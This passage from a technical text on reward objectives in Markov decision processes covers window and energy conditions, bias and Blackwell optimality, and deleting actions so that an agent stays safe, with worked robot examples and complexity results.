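| Windows of length ℓ from some step on | Polynomial in the model size and ℓ | Polynomial in the model size and ℓ |
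| Windows of some bounded length from some step on | In NP ∩ coNP, as hard as mean-payoff games | In NP ∩ coNP, as hard as mean-payoff games |

Games are easier to solve with fixed windows than with the plain limit average. In MDPs, the limit average is already easy to solve, so the main benefit of windows is what they can express. The direct version is hard in MDPs because the best action can depend on the total accumulated so far, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the required probability is 1.

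Games are much harder to solve when there are several rewards, each with its own window requirement. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the fixed version is then EXPTIME-complete, and that any algorithm for the bounded version would take time that grows faster than even towers of exponentials.

Window objectives also prevent an agent from compensating for failures by making them rare. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) studies agents that must meet one threshold on every possible run and a higher one with probability 1. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1 per step, or try to reach a state that gives 5 per step. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failed attempt takes two steps with reward 0. With windows of length 2, the agent must reach an average of 1 on every run and 5 with probability 1.

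To reach the better state with probability 1, the agent must keep trying until it succeeds. But on the run where every attempt fails, each failure leaves a window open for too long, which violates the first requirement. The agent can stop after 20 attempts and miss the better state only about once in a million runs, but it cannot meet both requirements exactly. With plain limit averages, it could meet both by making its attempts ever rarer.

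Gaba shows that these combined problems are in the same complexity classes as the separate ones, namely polynomial time for fixed windows (if ℓ is written in unary) and NP ∩ coNP for bounded windows. Gaba and Guha obtain the same complexity for maximising the expected window average subject to a guarantee. Finite memory is enough for this problem, whereas infinite memory can achieve more with the plain limit average.

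### Energy conditions

An energy condition treats rewards as deposits and withdrawals. Given an initial credit c, it requires

c + r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ 0 for every t.

This condition suits a battery, which must never run empty, however good its average charge is. In the run with losses at the powers of two, a credit of c covers the first c losses, and the next loss, at step 2ᶜ, violates the condition. No finite credit is therefore enough for the whole run, although a credit of 30 lasts for about a billion steps.

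The following runs all have a limit average of 0, but they differ under energy conditions and under windows at threshold 0:

| Rewards | Energy condition with some credit | Bounded windows from the first step | Bounded windows from some step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 at the powers of two, otherwise 0 | No | No | No |
| −1 once, then 0 forever | Yes | No | Yes |
| −1 and +1 in turn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
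| Growing blocks, losses before gains | No | No | No |
| Growing blocks, gains before losses | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows that energy conditions can allow long bad stretches. An agent that has built up a surplus of a million can lose 1 per step for the next million steps. A window objective rejects this because surplus from before a window opened doesn't count. But a run that meets the direct window objective with length ℓ also meets the energy condition with credit ℓW, since its total never falls below −ℓW.

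In two-player games, the agent can keep its energy from falling below zero with some initial credit exactly when it can guarantee a limit average of at least 0. Chatterjee and Doyen note that this equivalence fails in MDPs. Suppose a system gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1 at each step. Its limit average is 0.8, but if it starts with credit c, its energy still falls below zero at some point with probability (1/9)ᶜ⁺¹. This probability is about one in 31 billion for c = 10, and it is positive for every c.

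An energy condition that must hold with probability 1 in an MDP is as strict as one that must hold against an opponent, because any violation occurs after finitely many steps and every possible finite prefix has positive probability. Deciding whether some strategy satisfies the condition is in NP ∩ coNP, while the corresponding problem for limit averages can be solved in polynomial time.

Energy conditions can also limit how much memory an agent needs. In the two-state example from the previous section, where staying earns 1 per step and a two-step excursion earns 0, the agent could achieve an average of 1 by making excursions less and less often. With a threshold of 1 subtracted from every reward, staying earns 0 and each excursion loses 2, so the agent can't make infinitely many excursions on any finite credit. With a threshold of 0.98, staying earns 0.02 per step and an excursion loses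 1.96, which the agent can recover by staying for 98 steps, so it can repeat this pattern forever. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that in every MDP where an agent can meet both a parity condition and an energy condition with probability 1, it can do so with at most 2nW memory modes.

### Bias and Blackwell optimality

Instead of adding a requirement, a designer can keep the limit average as the main score and use early rewards to break ties. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe average reward as often "too asymptotic" and study a hierarchy of such tie-breakers. The first is the bias. If a policy has limit average g, also known as its gain, its bias is

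b = lim (as T → ∞) of E( (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + … + (r_T − g) ).

If these sums oscillate, b is the limit of their running averages. The bias measures how much more or less the policy collects in total than it would at a constant g per step.

Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step, and another loses 1,000 at step one and earns 1 at every later step. Both have a limit average of 1, but the first has a bias of 0 and the second has a bias of −1,001, so the first policy ranks higher by bias.

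Policies can also tie on both the average and the bias. For example, one policy might collect a single reward of 1 now, and another might collect the same reward a step later. Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, also settles these ties. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ₀ < 1 such that it maximises the discounted reward for every discount factor γ between γ₀ and 1. The policy that collects its reward now is therefore better. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that every finite MDP has a memoryless Blackwell optimal policy.

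Breaking ties by bias solves two problems that the latching machines left unsolved. With the reachability machine, early and late arrivals have the same limit average, but each step before arrival lowers the bias by 1, so the faster robot ranks higher. With the safety machine, all policies score 0 if a slip is certain in the long run. The bias is then the expected number of steps before the first slip, so a robot that slips after ten years ranks above one that slips on the first morning.

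*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses Blackwell optimality to formalise the goal of maximising accuracy while keeping responses short. Among the policies with the highest probability of success, this criterion selects those with the shortest responses.

But a tie-breaker only matters when there is a tie. For a memoryless policy, the discounted reward is

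g/(1 − γ) + b + a remainder that tends to 0 as γ → 1.

If one policy has a higher average by any amount δ > 0, its advantage δ/(1 − γ) exceeds any fixed difference in bias once γ is close enough to 1. The robot described earlier can raise its delivery rate from 0.50 to 0.51 by breaking a glass door, with a one-off penalty of a billion. The higher rate takes 100 billion steps to make up for the penalty, but breaking the door gives the higher discounted return once γ is above about 1 − 10⁻¹¹. Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore breaks the door.

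A fixed discount factor would make the agent weigh the penalty for using the door against the extra deliveries. With γ = 0.999, an extra 0.01 deliveries per step is worth about 10 in total, far less than the penalty. But as the section on single events showed, such a discount factor can also make the agent choose a quick, risky route to a goal over a slow, certain one.

Exact ties are also hard to learn. In Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy has an average reward of 2, and another has an average of 2 + θ but a lower immediate reward. The first policy is better if θ is 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0. For environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0. They also prove that a learner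 can stop after finitely many steps with a guarantee only if exactly one policy satisfies the standard optimality equations for average reward.

Even when the model is known, the discount factor may have to be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies games with chance in which one player moves at a time. It reports earlier results that 1/(1 − γ₀) can be on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states, which is about a billion for 90 states. The running time of standard discounted algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ), and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies in these games.

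A designer can also compare policies directly by average payoff, then by bias, then by further criteria of the same kind. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the number of criteria needed grows at most proportionally to √(n(1 + log W)).

### Removing actions that risk a violation

To protect the glass door whatever the gain from breaking it, a designer can delete actions from the model, as with the robot's drive to the office in the previous section. To find out which actions have to go, the designer computes the states from which the agent can stay safe forever:

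1. Start with all states where the bad label does not hold.
2. Delete every action that could lead outside the remaining states, however small the probability.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose the robot's building also has a balcony. The robot cannot stay there, and both ways back carry a small risk of falling onto the stairs. The first pass deletes both ways back and then the balcony. The second pass deletes the drive from the hall to the balcony, although that drive is safe. The robot can still wait in the hall or go to the charger.

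The remaining states and actions form a smaller MDP in which every policy is safe, so the designer can maximise the limit average there without penalties. Gaba proves a more general version for every requirement that a run still meets after its first few steps are removed. It applies to the states from which the agent can meet the requirement on every possible run.

For this computation, the designer needs to know which states are bad and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is. If the model includes an impossible transition, the agent may lose a useful action, but if it omits a possible one, the agent may keep a dangerous action. Data alone cannot rule out such an omission, since a rare enough accident may not show up in them.

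Because the method ignores probabilities, it avoids a one-in-a-billion risk as strictly as a 10% risk, however much reward that loses. If it deletes the start state, the designer has to use a latching machine instead.

The same procedure can enforce direct windows and energy conditions, because a finite beginning of a run can violate either one. For windows, the designer applies it to the enlarged model of Brihaye and colleagues and treats an overdue window as a bad state. For energy, each state must record the current credit, and the designer must cap the recorded value because the credit can grow without limit. The cap is safe because the true credit is never lower than the recorded one, but the agent can no longer count on credit above the cap to cover a later loss. In both cases, the designer must know the rewards as well as the possible transitions.
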